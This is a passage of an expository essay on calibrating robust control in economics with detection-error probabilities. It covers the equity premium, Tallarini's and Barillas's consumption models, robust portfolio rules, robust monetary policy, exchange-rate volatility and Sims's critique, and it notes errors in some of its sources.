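QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?* reconstructs the 2009 paper and reproduces its figures for quarterly US returns. Shares returned an average of 2.27% a quarter, and a safe asset returned 0.32%. The difference between the two returns had a standard deviation of 7.67%, so investors earned about 0.25 percentage points of extra return for each percentage point of standard deviation.

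Hansen and Ravi Jagannathan showed in 1991 what such a number requires of any model. Let M be the stochastic discount factor and ξ the return on shares minus the safe return. Buying shares with borrowed money costs nothing today, so E[Mξ] = 0, which means that E[M]E[ξ] equals minus the covariance of M and ξ. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Hence

σ(M)/E[M] ≥ |E[ξ]|/σ(ξ) ≈ 0.25.

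In the standard model, the left-hand side is roughly γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, times the standard deviation of consumption growth. That standard deviation is only half a percent a quarter, so γ has to be about 50.

With γ at 50, the standard model predicts too high a safe interest rate, because γ also measures how much the consumer dislikes any change in consumption over time, even a predictable one. If consumption grows by half a percent a quarter, the consumer wants to borrow heavily because they expect to be richer later. The safe rate would have to be about 25% a quarter to stop them. Economists call this the risk-free rate puzzle.

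Tallarini (2000), in *Risk-sensitive real business cycles*, avoided the problem by using Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin's preferences, in which separate parameters govern aversion to risk and willingness to move consumption between periods. When he raised the first and held the second fixed, the relative volatility of the model's aggregate quantities and the way they moved together hardly changed, but its predictions for asset prices became much better. With these preferences and QuantEcon's parameters, γ = 50 gives a safe return of about 0.9% a quarter instead of 25%.

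Lucas objected in 2003 that "no one has found risk aversion parameters of 50 or 100" in how people diversify their portfolios, which insurance deductibles they choose, how much extra pay they demand for jobs with risky earnings, or how much they spend on state lotteries.

Someone with γ = 50 would be strangely cautious, refusing a fifty-fifty bet that might lose them 1.5% of their wealth, however much they could win. Their utility is proportional to −W^(−49), where W is their wealth. A 1.5% loss makes their utility about 2.1 times as negative, while even an infinite gain only raises it to zero, so the bet always lowers their expected utility. Someone with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) accepts the same bet once the possible gain exceeds about 1.52%.

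### One equation, two consumers

Tallarini's consumer ranks consumption plans by a value V that satisfies

log V_t = (1 − β)c_t + [β/(1 − γ)] log E_t[V_{t+1}^(1−γ)],

where c_t is the logarithm of consumption and β is the discount factor. To see what this has to do with misspecification, define U_t = log V_t/(1 − β). Then V^(1−γ) is exp[(1 − β)(1 − γ)U]. Dividing the whole equation by 1 − β and writing θ for 1/[(1 − β)(γ − 1)] gives

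U_t = c_t − βθ log E_t[exp(−U_{t+1}/θ)].

Apart from the factor β, the last term is the value that the penalty form of robust control assigns to an uncertain future. The equation therefore also describes a consumer who has logarithmic utility, distrusts the reference model and pays θ per unit of relative entropy. Rearranging the definition of θ gives

γ = 1 + 1/[(1 − β)θ].

With β = 0.995, the risk aversion equivalent to a penalty parameter θ is 1 + 200/θ. A consumer with a penalty parameter of 4 therefore ranks every consumption plan in the model the same way as a consumer with a risk aversion of 51, and the two behave identically.

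The evidence that would make a value of γ believable is nevertheless different from the evidence that would make a value of θ believable. If γ measures a taste for safety, it should appear whenever people take risks, including bets on a fair coin. If θ measures doubt about a model of the economy, it need not affect a bet on a coin at all, because the consumer has no reason to distrust the odds. They can take the bet described above for a gain of just over 1.52% and still demand a large premium for holding shares. (A consumer who distrusted the coin as much as the economy would refuse, exactly as Tallarini's would.)

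This answers some of Lucas's evidence better than the rest. State lotteries have published odds, so they reveal little about fear of misspecification. Nobody publishes the odds on a share portfolio or a career in sales, so a person who fears that their model of the economy is wrong should be cautious there too. Lucas, however, counted portfolios and occupations among the places where extreme caution had not appeared.

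Barillas and colleagues therefore judged θ by the detection-error probability p, which does not depend on how people gamble. They tried this on two models of consumption for which Tallarini's method required very different values of γ.

### Permanent and temporary shocks

The reference models describe American consumption per head from 1948 to 2006, which gives T = 235 quarterly growth rates. In the first, log consumption is a random walk with drift:

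c_{t+1} = c_t + μ + σε_{t+1},

with μ = 0.00495, σ = 0.005 and ε a standard normal shock. Consumption grows by about 2% a year, and every shock changes its level permanently.

The second model is trend-stationary, meaning that consumption fluctuates around a fixed growth path and tends to return to it:

c_t = ζ + μt + z_t, where z_{t+1} = ρz_t + σε_{t+1}.

Here μ = 0.00418, σ = 0.005, ρ = 0.98 and ζ = −4.48. A shock fades by 2% a quarter and takes about 34 quarters to lose half its effect.

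The two models look much alike over a few years. Okubo reports a standard error of 0.010 for the 2009 paper's estimate of ρ, so the estimate is two standard errors below one, the value at which shocks are permanent. The usual statistical test rules out permanent shocks only when the gap is at least about 3.4 standard errors. A consumer with this record therefore has good reason to be unsure which model is right, even without considering errors within either model.

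The size of the worst-case shift is again the effect of a one-standard-deviation shock on lifetime value, divided by θ. In the random walk, a bad shock lowers log consumption by σ in every later quarter. The discounted sum of these losses is σ(1 + β + β² + …), or σ/(1 − β), so the mean shift is

w = −σ/[(1 − β)θ].

In the trend-stationary model the loss shrinks by the factor ρ each quarter. The sum becomes σ(1 + βρ + (βρ)² + …), and

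w = −σ/[(1 − βρ)θ].

With σ = 0.005 and β = 0.995, a bad shock lowers the random-walk consumer's lifetime value by exactly 1 unit, so w = −1/θ. It lowers the trend-stationary consumer's by 0.005/0.0249, or about 0.2 units, so w is only about −0.2/θ. A consumer whose losses are temporary gains less from guarding against them, so with the same θ, that consumer guards against a model much closer to the reference model.

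The effect is large enough to make a fixed θ misleading. At θ = 5.98, equivalent to γ = 34, the random-walk consumer guards against a shift of 0.167, and p is 0.10. At the same θ, the trend-stationary consumer guards against a shift of 0.034, and p is 0.40.

### The same detection-error probability in both models

Barillas and colleagues held p fixed instead. Because the worst case is a constant shift in a normal shock, the formula from the previous section gives the permitted w directly from p and the 235 quarters. The equations above then give θ, and hence γ. For p = 0.10, the shift is −0.167 in both models, which corresponds to γ = 34 in the random walk and γ = 168 in the trend-stationary model. The table uses QuantEcon's formulas to extend the calculation to other values of p.

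| Detection-error probability p | Size of mean shift w | γ, random walk | γ, trend-stationary | Market price of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.068 | 15 | 69 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.110 | 23 | 110 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.167 | 34 | 168 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.215 | 44 | 215 | 0.22 |
| 0.03 | 0.245 | 50 | 245 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.304 | 62 | 303 | 0.32 |

Both models reach the observed 0.25 at p of about 0.03. Interpreted as risk aversion, the two values of γ in that row differ by a factor of five, but they represent the same fear of misspecification.

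The text of the QuantEcon lecture gives a different value, around 75, for the γ at which the trend-stationary model reaches the bound, but the lecture's own formulas contradict it. At γ = 75, the mean shift is 0.074 and the market price of risk is 0.08, less than a third of what is needed. Both reach 0.25 only when γ is about 245. Okubo, taking his values from the 2009 paper, uses 50 for the random walk and 250 for the trend-stationary model, so the 75 is almost certainly an error in the lecture.

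Okubo also calculated p at these two values, for which the 2009 paper had given only a range of 0.01 to 0.05. He obtained 0.0302 for the random walk, with a standard error of 0.0051, and 0.0277 for the trend-stationary model, with a standard error of 0.0490. The second estimate is so imprecise because, at a given γ, the shift depends heavily on ρ. With γ = 250, lowering ρ by one standard error, from 0.98 to 0.97, would give a p of about 0.09, which is a moderate doubt, while raising it by one standard error, to 0.99, would give a p below 0.001, which is an absurd one.

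The agreement between the two models, which QuantEcon calls "striking", is the pattern that Anderson and colleagues had already explained, in which the size of the shift determines both p and the price of doubt. In the random walk, the logarithm of the stochastic discount factor is a constant minus (σ − w)ε, so its standard deviation is σ + |w|, and the trend-stationary model gives almost exactly the same figure. The agreement therefore gives no independent reason to think that consumers have these doubts.

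At p = 0.03, ordinary risk aversion under logarithmic utility accounts for only 0.005 of the total, and doubt accounts for the other 0.245.

The match with asset prices is also less complete than the table suggests. The figure of 0.25 is the lowest point of Hansen and Jagannathan's bound, which rises steeply if a model gets the average safe return wrong. With γ = 50, the random-walk model predicts a safe return of 0.88% a quarter, against the observed 0.32%. For a discount factor with the mean this implies, the bound computed from both assets is about 0.93. Making the consumer more patient would lower the predicted safe return, to about 0.37% as β approaches one, without changing w or p. Barillas and colleagues claim only that plausible values of p give prices that "approach" the bounds.

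Other economists have explained the premium by adding features such as small persistent changes in growth or rare disasters to the consumption process. These features are hard to confirm from consumption data. Bidder and Smith (2018), in *Doubts and Variability*, showed that a consumer who is averse to ambiguity may behave as if such features exist even when they do not. An economist who uses prices to infer the consumption process can then reach the wrong conclusion.

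### Paying to remove risk, paying to remove doubt

High estimates of γ also imply that economic fluctuations do more harm, a conclusion Barillas and colleagues wanted to overturn. Lucas had estimated that people would give up about 0.05% of their consumption to be rid of fluctuations, which suggests that economists should worry much less about smoothing the business cycle than about growth. But the fraction is far larger if people are as averse to risk as Tallarini's fit requires, and several economists had taken high risk premia as evidence that fluctuations greatly reduce welfare.

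QuantEcon repeats Lucas's calculation for the random walk. It compares the actual, uncertain consumption path with a smooth one that has the same average level in every quarter, and asks how far consumption on the smooth path could be lowered before the consumer became indifferent. For a consumer with logarithmic utility and no doubts, the reduction in log consumption is

βσ²/[2(1 − β)] = 0.0025,

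or about 0.25% of consumption. This is higher than Lucas's figure, partly because every shock in the random walk is permanent. With a finite θ, the formula is multiplied by γ. At p = 0.10, where γ is 34.4, the total is 0.0857, which QuantEcon reports as 8.9%. (That percentage is relative to the reduced level of consumption. Relative to the original level, the consumer gives up 8.2%.)

If γ is interpreted as risk aversion, people would pay the whole 8.9% to eliminate fluctuations whose probabilities they know. If γ is interpreted as doubt about the model, risk accounts for only the first 0.25%, and the consumer would pay the rest to stop worrying that growth is lower than the reference model implies. Barillas and colleagues concluded that risk premia contain information about the benefits of removing model uncertainty, but little about the cost of the fluctuations that Lucas had studied.

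These benefits depend on whether the consumer uses the penalty or constraint form of robust control. The 8.9% figure is for the penalty form, which counts only half of the worst-case loss. In the constraint form, the doubt component doubles from 0.083 to 0.166 in log units, with no change in p or asset prices. Even a reader who accepts the analysis so far can therefore be unsure by a factor of two about the value of removing doubt.

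The costs of model uncertainty also depend on the consumption model. According to the 2009 abstract, a fixed p gives virtually identical asset prices and virtually identical costs of model uncertainty in the random walk and trend-stationary models. The asset prices do agree, but the claim about costs is hard to reconcile with QuantEcon's formulas. The doubt component of the cost is βσ|w|/[2(1 − β)] in the random walk model, and the trend-stationary version has 1 − βρ in place of 1 − β. At p = 0.10, this component is 0.083 in the random walk model and 0.017 in the trend-stationary model, a fivefold difference.

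At p = 0.03, the worst-case model keeps lowering the random-walk consumer's expected log consumption by a further 0.0012 every quarter, so the gap from the baseline model reaches 0.29 after sixty years. In the trend-stationary model, the pull back towards the trend offsets more of each quarter's reduction as the gap grows, and the gap levels off at about 0.06. Asset prices over a single quarter depend only on the size of the quarterly shift, which is the same in both models, but lifetime welfare also depends on how the losses accumulate.

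Reducing risk can also reduce doubt. Suppose the economy became half as volatile, and people eventually had a record of the calmer economy as long as the present one. They could then estimate average growth twice as accurately. With p still at 0.10, the worst-case shift would remain 0.167 standard deviations, but a standard deviation would be half as large, so the doubt component in the random walk would fall from 0.083 to 0.042. A policy that smoothed consumption would be worth more than Lucas's small estimate, because it would also make growth easier to measure.

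### How reasonable is a doubt at p = 0.03?

Doubt can explain the whole premium only if p = 0.03 is plausible. At that value, the worst-case model lowers average consumption growth from 2.0% to 1.5% a year. Fearing a drop of half a percentage point seems reasonable, especially for someone planning decades ahead, and the shift is far too small to notice in any single quarter. QuantEcon describes the consumer's fears as "moderate" and "difficult-to-dismiss".

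The standard error understates the uncertainty about growth. When QuantEcon rebuilt the consumption series for the same quarters from official data, average growth was 0.00550 a quarter, compared with 0.00495 in the 2009 paper. The difference of 0.00055 comes from how economists measure consumption, prices and population, and it is almost half as large as the error the consumer fears at p = 0.03. The formula for p assumes that the data contain no such measurement problems.

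The size of the premium to be explained is also uncertain. If the returns cover about 235 quarters, the ratio of 0.25 has a standard error of roughly 0.065. If the true ratio were one standard error lower, at about 0.19, explaining it would require a detection-error probability p of 0.08 rather than 0.03. So p = 0.03 may look extreme partly because shareholders in the postwar United States were lucky.

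The less favourable interpretation begins with the estimate of average growth, which has a standard error of σ/√T, or 0.00033 a quarter. A shift of w puts the worst-case growth rate |w|√T standard errors below the estimate, which equals −2Φ⁻¹(p) by the formula for p. At p = 0.03 the distance is 3.8 standard errors. QuantEcon says that for p between 0.05 and 0.20 the worst-case growth rate stays inside or very near a band of two standard errors, but this is true only of the upper part of that range. The distance is 1.7 standard errors at p = 0.20, 2 at p = 0.16, 2.6 at p = 0.10 and 3.3 at p = 0.05.

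An economist would readily reject a hypothesis that lay 3.8 standard errors from an estimate. The detection-error probability makes the same gap look less decisive because it averages over all the records that either model might have produced, and places the dividing line between the models halfway, 1.9 standard errors from each. But the consumer has one particular record, and the economist has fitted the reference model to it. In the random walk, average growth in the record therefore equals the reference model's μ, so the shocks sum to zero and the log likelihood ratio of the worst-case model to the reference model is −Tw²/2. At p = 0.03 this is −7.1, which means the data favour the reference model by about 1,200 to 1. The odds are 27 to 1 at p = 0.10 and only 4 to 1 at p = 0.20.

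A consumer who started with equal confidence in the two models and saw this record would therefore give the worst case at p = 0.03 a probability of less than one in a thousand. Defenders of the calibration can reply that p was meant to measure how well records of this length separate two models in general, and that a fitted mean makes any reference model look better than it deserves. That reply is reasonable for a p of 0.10 or 0.20. At p = 0.03, however, the odds against the worst case are 1,200 to 1, and the allowance for overfitting and faulty data would have to be very large to leave real doubt about which model fits better.

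The claim that doubt explains only part of the observed market price of risk is easier to defend. Doubt at p = 0.20 produces a price of 0.12, a little under half of the observed figure, and doubt at p = 0.10 produces 0.17, about two-thirds. To produce the same two prices, Tallarini's consumer would need a risk aversion of 23 and 34 respectively in the random walk model, and 110 and 168 in the trend-stationary model, all well above what Lucas was willing to believe.

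## Calibrated caution in portfolios, monetary policy and exchange rates, 2004–2013

The consumer in the previous section has to consume whatever the economy produces, so doubt changes only the prices at which they would trade. An investor who takes prices as given can respond to doubt by changing how many shares they hold, and a central bank can respond by changing how it sets its interest rate. From about 2004, economists used detection-error probabilities to calibrate these responses. They found that doubt makes the investor hold fewer shares and, in the best-known models of monetary policy, makes the central bank move its interest rate more.

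### How many shares to hold

In 1969 Robert Merton worked out what fraction of their wealth an investor with constant relative risk aversion γ should hold in shares. The answer depends on the volatility of shares, σ, and on their Sharpe ratio, λ, which is the expected return above the safe rate divided by σ. If the investor holds a fraction h, the expected growth of their wealth beyond the safe rate, less an allowance for risk, is

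hλσ − γh²σ²/2.

The investor's best choice is to hold a fraction h = λ/(γσ) of their wealth in shares, where λ is the Sharpe ratio, γ is risk aversion and σ is volatility. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 a year, volatility of 16% and γ = 2, the fraction is 125%, so the investor borrows an amount equal to a quarter of their wealth to buy more shares.

Now suppose that the investor trusts the volatility but fears that the mean return is too high by up to w standard deviations a year. For anyone who owns shares, the worst case is the largest downward shift, so λ − w takes the place of λ and

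h = (λ − w)/(γσ).

If w exceeds λ, the investor holds no shares. Shorting them would not help, because the worst case would then be an upward shift. Biagini and Pınar (2016), in *The robust Merton problem of an ambiguity averse investor*, derived a closed-form rule for an investor who is also unsure about volatility, and found that this investor behaves like one who is certain of the worst-case parameters.

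The formula for normal shocks gives w from the detection-error probability p and the length of the record.

| p | 50 years of data | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 79% | 92% | 102% |
| 0.20 | 51% | 72% | 88% |
| 0.10 | 12% | 45% | 68% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 22% | 52% |

With fifty years of data and a detection-error probability of p = 0.10, an investor who would otherwise borrow to buy shares puts only 12% of their wealth into them. Below p = 0.079, they hold none. The calibration therefore still allows strong caution, although it prevents an adviser from choosing the entropy bound arbitrarily.

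The advice is so cautious because average returns are hard to measure. The reference model's expected return is 6.4 percentage points a year above the safe rate. With volatility of 16%, fifty years of data leave a standard error of about 2.3 points on that estimate. The worst-case premium is 0.6 points at p = 0.10 and 2.6 points at p = 0.20. In the random-walk model of consumption, a distortion about as hard to detect lowered expected growth by only about a third of a percentage point a year, because consumption is far less volatile than share prices.

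At p = 0.10 and fifty years, this caution lowers the investor's risk-adjusted gain over the safe rate from 4% a year to 0.7% if the reference model is right. If the worst-case model is right, someone who trusts the reference model and holds 125% does 3.3% a year worse than the safe rate, while the robust investor does very slightly better than it. Caution costs the investor w²/(2γ), or 3.3% a year, under the reference model and saves exactly the same amount under the worst case.

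The trade is therefore fair only to someone who thinks the two models are about equally likely. But at this value of p, as in the consumption example, a record whose average return equals the reference mean favours the reference model by 27 to 1. An investor who weighted the two models by those odds would hold about 121% in shares. A defender can reply that the record may overstate the return to expect from shares, and that robust control is meant for people who can't assign such weights. Still, the gap between 121% and 12% is very large for a doubt that economists usually describe as reasonable.

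### Maenhout's rule

Maenhout (2004), in *Robust Portfolio Rules and Asset Pricing*, expressed doubt through a penalty instead of the hard limit used above. The usual penalty uses a fixed θ, measured in units of utility. When γ is above one, the same proportional gain in wealth adds less utility for a richer investor. The investor therefore fears misspecification less as wealth grows, even if the evidence has not changed. Maenhout removed this wealth effect by scaling the penalty with the investor's utility.

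In the notation used here, with θ now a pure number, the worst-case model minimises

h(λ − w)σ − γh²σ²/2 + θw²/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = hσ/θ. Putting this back leaves hλσ − (γ + 1/θ)h²σ²/2, and the best fraction is

h = λ/[(γ + 1/θ)σ].

The investor behaves like the one in Merton's model, but with effective risk aversion of γ + 1/θ instead of γ. Maenhout found that robustness "dramatically decreases" the demand for shares, and that effective risk aversion, unlike ordinary risk aversion, depends on the investor's environment.

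In the stock example, the investor with γ = 2 needs an effective risk aversion of about 21 to hold 12% in shares. If p stays at 0.10 and the record grows to a hundred years, effective risk aversion falls to 5.6, although the investor's tastes are the same. Under the penalty form, the investor also never abandons shares completely, because the harm from a lower mean approaches zero as h does, and the worst-case shift shrinks with it.

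If every investor followed this rule, someone would still have to own the shares, so the expected return on shares would have to rise. Maenhout obtained an equity premium of 4% to 6% and a lower safe rate with parameters he considered reasonable. Both changes help with the puzzles about asset returns.

Maenhout returned to the problem in *Robust Portfolio Rules and Detection-Error Probabilities for a Mean-Reverting Risk Premium* (2006), with a premium that varies over time and tends to revert to its average. A changing premium gives an investor a second reason to own shares, called hedging demand, because losses on shares usually come with higher expected returns later. Maenhout found that doubt lowers the fraction of the portfolio held in shares but raises the proportion of that holding due to hedging.

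Doubt nevertheless had a smaller effect than with a constant premium, because the worst-case model was easier to tell from the reference model. He calculated p from the probability distribution of the likelihood ratio, which he recovered by inverting its Fourier transform. Reusing a value of θ from the simpler problem would have made the investor too fearful.

Investors can also differ in which departures from the reference model they fear. In *Model Ambiguity versus Model Misspecification in Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing*, Balter, Maenhout and Xing (2023) started from a reference model in which returns are independent over time. Investors with γ above one want to hedge, so they fear that good and bad returns persist, which would make hedging impossible. Investors with γ below one want to speculate on changing opportunities and fear the opposite.

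### Central banks that react more strongly

An investor can avoid the effects of errors about shares by not owning them, but a central bank cannot avoid the effects of errors in its model by leaving the interest rate alone. Inflation and output still respond to shocks, possibly in ways the model fails to predict.

Giordani and Söderlind (2004), in *Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies*, studied this with a standard New Keynesian model, in which firms change their prices only occasionally and both firms and households look ahead. Let y be the gap between output and its normal level, π inflation and i the interest rate. The reference model is

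y_t = E_t y_{t+1} − 0.5(i_t − E_t π_{t+1}) + d_t,

π_t = 0.99E_t π_{t+1} + 0.645y_t + c_t,

where d is a shock to demand and c a shock to firms' costs. A fraction 0.8 of each shock carries over to the next period. The bank wants to keep π² + 0.5y² + 0.2i² low, and it chooses its policy afresh every period because it can't bind itself to future actions.

The robustness parameter θ was set so that the detection-error probability p was 0.20 with 150 observations, and firms and households were assumed to share the central bank's reference model and its doubts about that model. A bank without such doubts sets the interest rate at 3.0d + 1.9c, where d is the demand shock and c is the cost shock. The robust bank sets it at 3.5d + 2.4c, so it responds about 17% more strongly to demand shocks and 26% more strongly to cost shocks.

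The reason, as in Ball's model, is persistence. Small errors about how long shocks last are hard to detect, so shocks last longer in the worst-case model. A simpler problem shows why longer-lasting shocks call for more action. Suppose a deviation x in inflation will be ax next quarter if the bank does nothing, and removing an amount u of it adds ru² to the bank's loss. The bank minimises (ax − u)² + ru², which gives u = ax/(1 + r). The best response is proportional to a, the persistence the bank expects, so a pessimistic bank, which expects more persistence, acts more strongly.

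Pessimism can also make a central bank more tolerant of inflation. A bank that aims for output above the normal level and can't commit to future policy is tempted to stimulate the economy, and average inflation ends up higher than anyone wants. Giordani and Söderlind found that a robust bank's doubt about its model makes inflation higher still, because the bank fears that output will fall further below its target and is more tempted to stimulate.

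Robust policy does not always mean stronger reactions. Giordani and Söderlind note that the result depends on the model and the central bank's goals, and that Hansen and Sargent have a counterexample. William Brainard had shown in 1967 that policymakers who are unsure how much effect their policy has should often do less, because a larger move then adds more uncertainty. Doubt about the problem itself, rather than the policy's effect, can call for a stronger response.

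### What the stronger reaction costs

Dennis, Leitemo and Söderström (2006), in *Methods for Robust Control*, measured how well such a bank does when its fears are unfounded. In their more detailed model, households get used to a level of consumption, some firms raise prices in line with past inflation, and shocks hit technology, household preferences and firms' markups. The bank can commit to a policy. Its loss function puts a weight of 1 on squared inflation, 0.5 on the squared output gap and 0.05 on the squared interest rate. They set p at 0.20 with 200 quarters of data.

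They solved the problem under two timing assumptions. In the first, the bank decides after seeing the current shocks and fears only that the reference model has the means of future shocks wrong. In the second, it decides how it will respond before seeing the current shocks, and it also fears that the shocks are more volatile than the model implies.

| | Inflation variance | Output-gap variance | Interest-rate variance | Loss |
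|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 0.769 | 0.066 | 13.6 | 1.444 |
| Robust, after seeing shocks | 1.015 | 0.065 | 23.2 | 2.147 |
| Robust, before seeing shocks | 0.722 | 0.071 | 15.2 | 1.475 |

All three rows describe an economy in which the reference model is true. The robust bank reacts more strongly under both timings, cutting the interest rate further when technology improves and raising it further when markups rise. Its loss is 49% higher than under the ordinary policy when it decides after seeing the shocks, but only 2.1% higher when it decides beforehand. About two-thirds of the 49% increase comes from larger swings in the interest rate, which the bank dislikes, and most of the rest comes from more variable inflation.

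The two robust policies have the same detection-error probability and are based on almost the same model, yet the loss from one is more than twenty times the loss from the other. Dennis and colleagues trace most of the difference to preference shocks that households expect in the future. Errors in the means of these shocks have large effects that the bank can't easily offset, whereas errors in their volatility matter much less. When they removed the expected preference shocks from the model, the ranking of the two losses reversed.

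A value of p therefore limits how implausible the feared model may be, but is little guide to how much performance a bank gives up by guarding against it. Under the worst-case models, the robust policies produce losses of 2.255 and 1.776, which are 56% and 23% above the loss from ordinary policy when the reference model is true. (The paper's text gives the second increase as 21%, which doesn't match its table.) Dennis and colleagues do not report how ordinary policy would perform under those worst cases, so their results show how much a bank gives up by using the robust policies, but not how much those policies would reduce its losses if a worst case occurred.

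### Fear in the private sector

Giordani and Söderlind also separated the public's doubts from the central bank's. They fixed the bank's policy at a version of the Taylor rule, i = 1.5π + 0.5y, so that only firms and households could respond to doubt. They again set the detection-error probability p at 0.20 with 150 observations and assumed that the reference model was true.

The variance of output rose by about 3%, but that of inflation rose by 46%. Firms and households feared that 86% of a demand shock would carry over each period, compared with 80% in the reference model. If we ignore the smaller links between the two kinds of shock, the half-life of a demand shock is 4.6 periods in the feared model and 3.1 in the reference model. Firms that expect costs or demand to stay high for longer raise their prices more today, so their precaution produces some of the inflation volatility they fear.

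A central bank with a better model might reduce this volatility by publishing its forecasts. Giordani and Söderlind show that, in an example where the public knows the bank's model is accurate, publication restores the outcome that would occur if the public had no doubts. They call their assumptions unrealistic, and the example depends heavily on the public's complete trust in the bank. Still, a bank worried only about its own model would miss this remedy, which works because the damage comes from public doubts that evidence could remove.

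### Volatile exchange rates

Asset prices should also be more volatile when forecasters fear persistence. Giordani and Söderlind adapt an example from Hansen and Sargent in which a share price is the discounted sum of expected dividends. A dividend of x gives a price of x/(1 − 0.98a), where a is the fraction of a change in dividends that investors expect to persist each period. Raising a from 0.99 to 1 raises the standard deviation of the price by about 50%. By the formula for a constant shift, which is only a rough guide here, p is about 0.3 after 150 observations, so an error that is hard to detect can have a large effect.

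Djeutem and Kasa (2012), in *Robustness and Exchange Rate Volatility*, asked whether such caution could explain why currencies fluctuate so much. In the monetary model of exchange rates, a currency's value depends on expected future fundamentals, meaning the two countries' money supplies and national outputs. They compared this model with quarterly data from 1973 to 2011 on the dollar's rate against the Australian dollar, Canadian dollar, Danish krone, yen, Swiss franc and pound.

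Robert Shiller pointed out that a rational forecast should vary less than the outcome, because the outcome also includes surprises. Djeutem and Kasa calculated the value each exchange rate should have had, given the fundamentals that followed. The variance of the actual rates was between 3 and 32 times that of these values. They also ran four tests designed for data without a fixed trend. Two gave ratios of actual to predicted variance between about 1 and 2.4, and the other two gave ratios from about 3 to more than 200.

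Djeutem and Kasa then gave traders a simple reference model, in which changes in fundamentals partly persist from quarter to quarter, and made them fear misspecification. With the greatest possible fear, the model predicted too much volatility. The observed gap between the exchange rate and fundamentals had only 22% to 48% of the predicted variance. They therefore weakened the fear by raising θ until the predicted variance matched the observed one. This reverses the usual calibration, because they found θ from the prices and then calculated p.

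| Currency | θ | p, 150 quarters | p, 100 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar | 1.0442 | 0.083 | 0.107 |
| Canadian dollar | 1.0349 | 0.109 | 0.131 |
| Danish krone | 1.0178 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Yen | 1.0273 | 0.119 | 0.140 |
| Swiss franc | 1.0454 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| Pound | 1.0220 | 0.131 | 0.151 |

They concluded that detection-error probabilities of 10% to 20% could explain the observed volatility, although the values in their table range from 7.5% to 15.1%. They included the shorter record because traders did not have the full sample at the time.

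These probabilities appear to rest on a mistake in the algebra. In this version of the problem, the worst-case model multiplies the standard deviation of shocks to fundamentals by 1 + κ, where

κ = β²/[(θ − β²)(1 − ρβ)],

β is the discount factor of 0.98, and ρ is the persistence of changes in fundamentals. For the Swiss franc, with θ = 1.0454 and ρ = 0.092, the shocks become about 13 times as large. For the pound they become about 31 times as large. A statistician could hardly fail to notice such a difference over 150 quarters. Even a single quarter of Swiss data would bring p down to about 0.08, roughly the value that Djeutem and Kasa report for the whole record.

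The formula for the variance of the test mistakenly divides by (1 + κ)², but the paper's own definition requires (1 + κ)⁴. The printed formula reproduces the 0.075 in the table. With the correction, p is practically zero for all six currencies. The feared models change the volatility of shocks, a kind of change that Anderson and colleagues had advised leaving out of the worst case.

The corrected result agrees better with earlier work on shares. Djeutem and Kasa report that in 2008 Lewis and Whiteman tried to explain the volatility of the US stock market, and needed implausibly small values of p when investors tested their models on dividends alone. Lewis and Whiteman obtained reasonable values when the test used both dividends and share prices. But their model fit share prices better because its investors were fearful, so adding prices to the test was bound to make the feared model look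 more plausible.

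## Whether difficulty of detection is the right limit, 2001–2026

Lars Svensson and Christopher Sims criticised robust control in work on monetary policy in 2000 and 2001, before most of these calibrations existed. Svensson objected that its policy advice depends too heavily on where the modeller draws the boundary of the ambiguity set. Sims doubted that worst-case reasoning is a sound standard for decisions at all, and thought economists were applying it to the wrong uncertainties. Detection-error probabilities provide a statistical basis for choosing the boundary, which addresses much of Svensson's objection but little of Sims's.

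### Sure losses and missing uncertainties

Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, objects that the maxmin rule violates the sure-thing principle in Savage's theory. Under this principle, a choice between two acts should not depend on circumstances in which both have the same result. Someone who applies the maxmin rule afresh to each new choice can therefore accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money, known as a Dutch book.

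Ellsberg's urn shows how this can happen. Suppose a person thinks the urn may hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, and owns two tickets, one paying $100 if the ball is red and one paying $100 if it is black. Together the tickets are worth exactly $100. Someone offers $35 for the red ticket. The owner considers that ticket alone, gives it a worst-case value of $30, and sells. They then sell the black ticket at the same price for the same reason, and have exchanged a certain $100 for $70.

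An owner who considered both tickets together would have refused the first offer, because it leaves them with $35 and a ticket worth $30 at worst. Defenders of robust control can reply that their decision maker does consider everything together. Hansen and Sargent's planner solves a single problem that covers all future choices, and acts throughout as if they believed one worst-case model. This is a good reply for one planner with one problem, but it doesn't apply to an organisation whose departments each plan for their own worst case.

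Calibration reduces the possible loss. If the owner has seen 200 draws from the urn, half of them black, then p = 0.10 permits a shift of 0.18 standard deviations, or about nine balls. The range narrows to between 41 and 59 black balls, and the most a trader can extract falls from $40 to about $18.

Sims saw a use for worst-case calculations. He compared them to the standard priors that statisticians start from, because both can alert a policymaker to beliefs they had overlooked but might hold on reflection. He thought the policymaker should then examine the beliefs that the worst case implies and discard them if they make no sense. He was willing to let someone buying a washing machine take shortcuts that he would not accept from a central bank. He disliked Hansen and Sargent's suggestion that policymakers share the doubts of the private agents in their model, because it turns a description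 of how people behave into advice on how officials should behave.

In *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, Kuester and Wieland (2005) found the policy with the best worst-case result across four models in use at the European Central Bank, and judged the resulting loss in expected performance to be moderate. They then worked out which prior probabilities would lead a Bayesian to the same policy. Those priors put heavy weight on one model, so a policymaker can check the policy by asking whether they have that much confidence in that model. The detection-error probability is a weaker check, because it measures how hard the worst case would be to refute with data, and a policymaker may have other reasons to disbelieve it.

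Sims's other complaint was that economists applied robust control to minor uncertainties and made dogmatic assumptions about major ones. The papers he discussed allowed for doubt about the coefficients of linear approximations of the economy. He worried more that economists did not know whether steady inflation raises or lowers output in the long run, or how easily an economy could fall into a deflationary spiral, with interest rates near zero and the central bank no longer in control of prices. None of the three applied papers took into account that interest rates cannot fall far below zero.

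He used a small example to show what a model of this kind leaves out. A policymaker chooses x to bring ax as close as possible to a target y, but is unsure of a, which has mean ā and variance σ². The best choice is

x = āy/(ā² + σ²).

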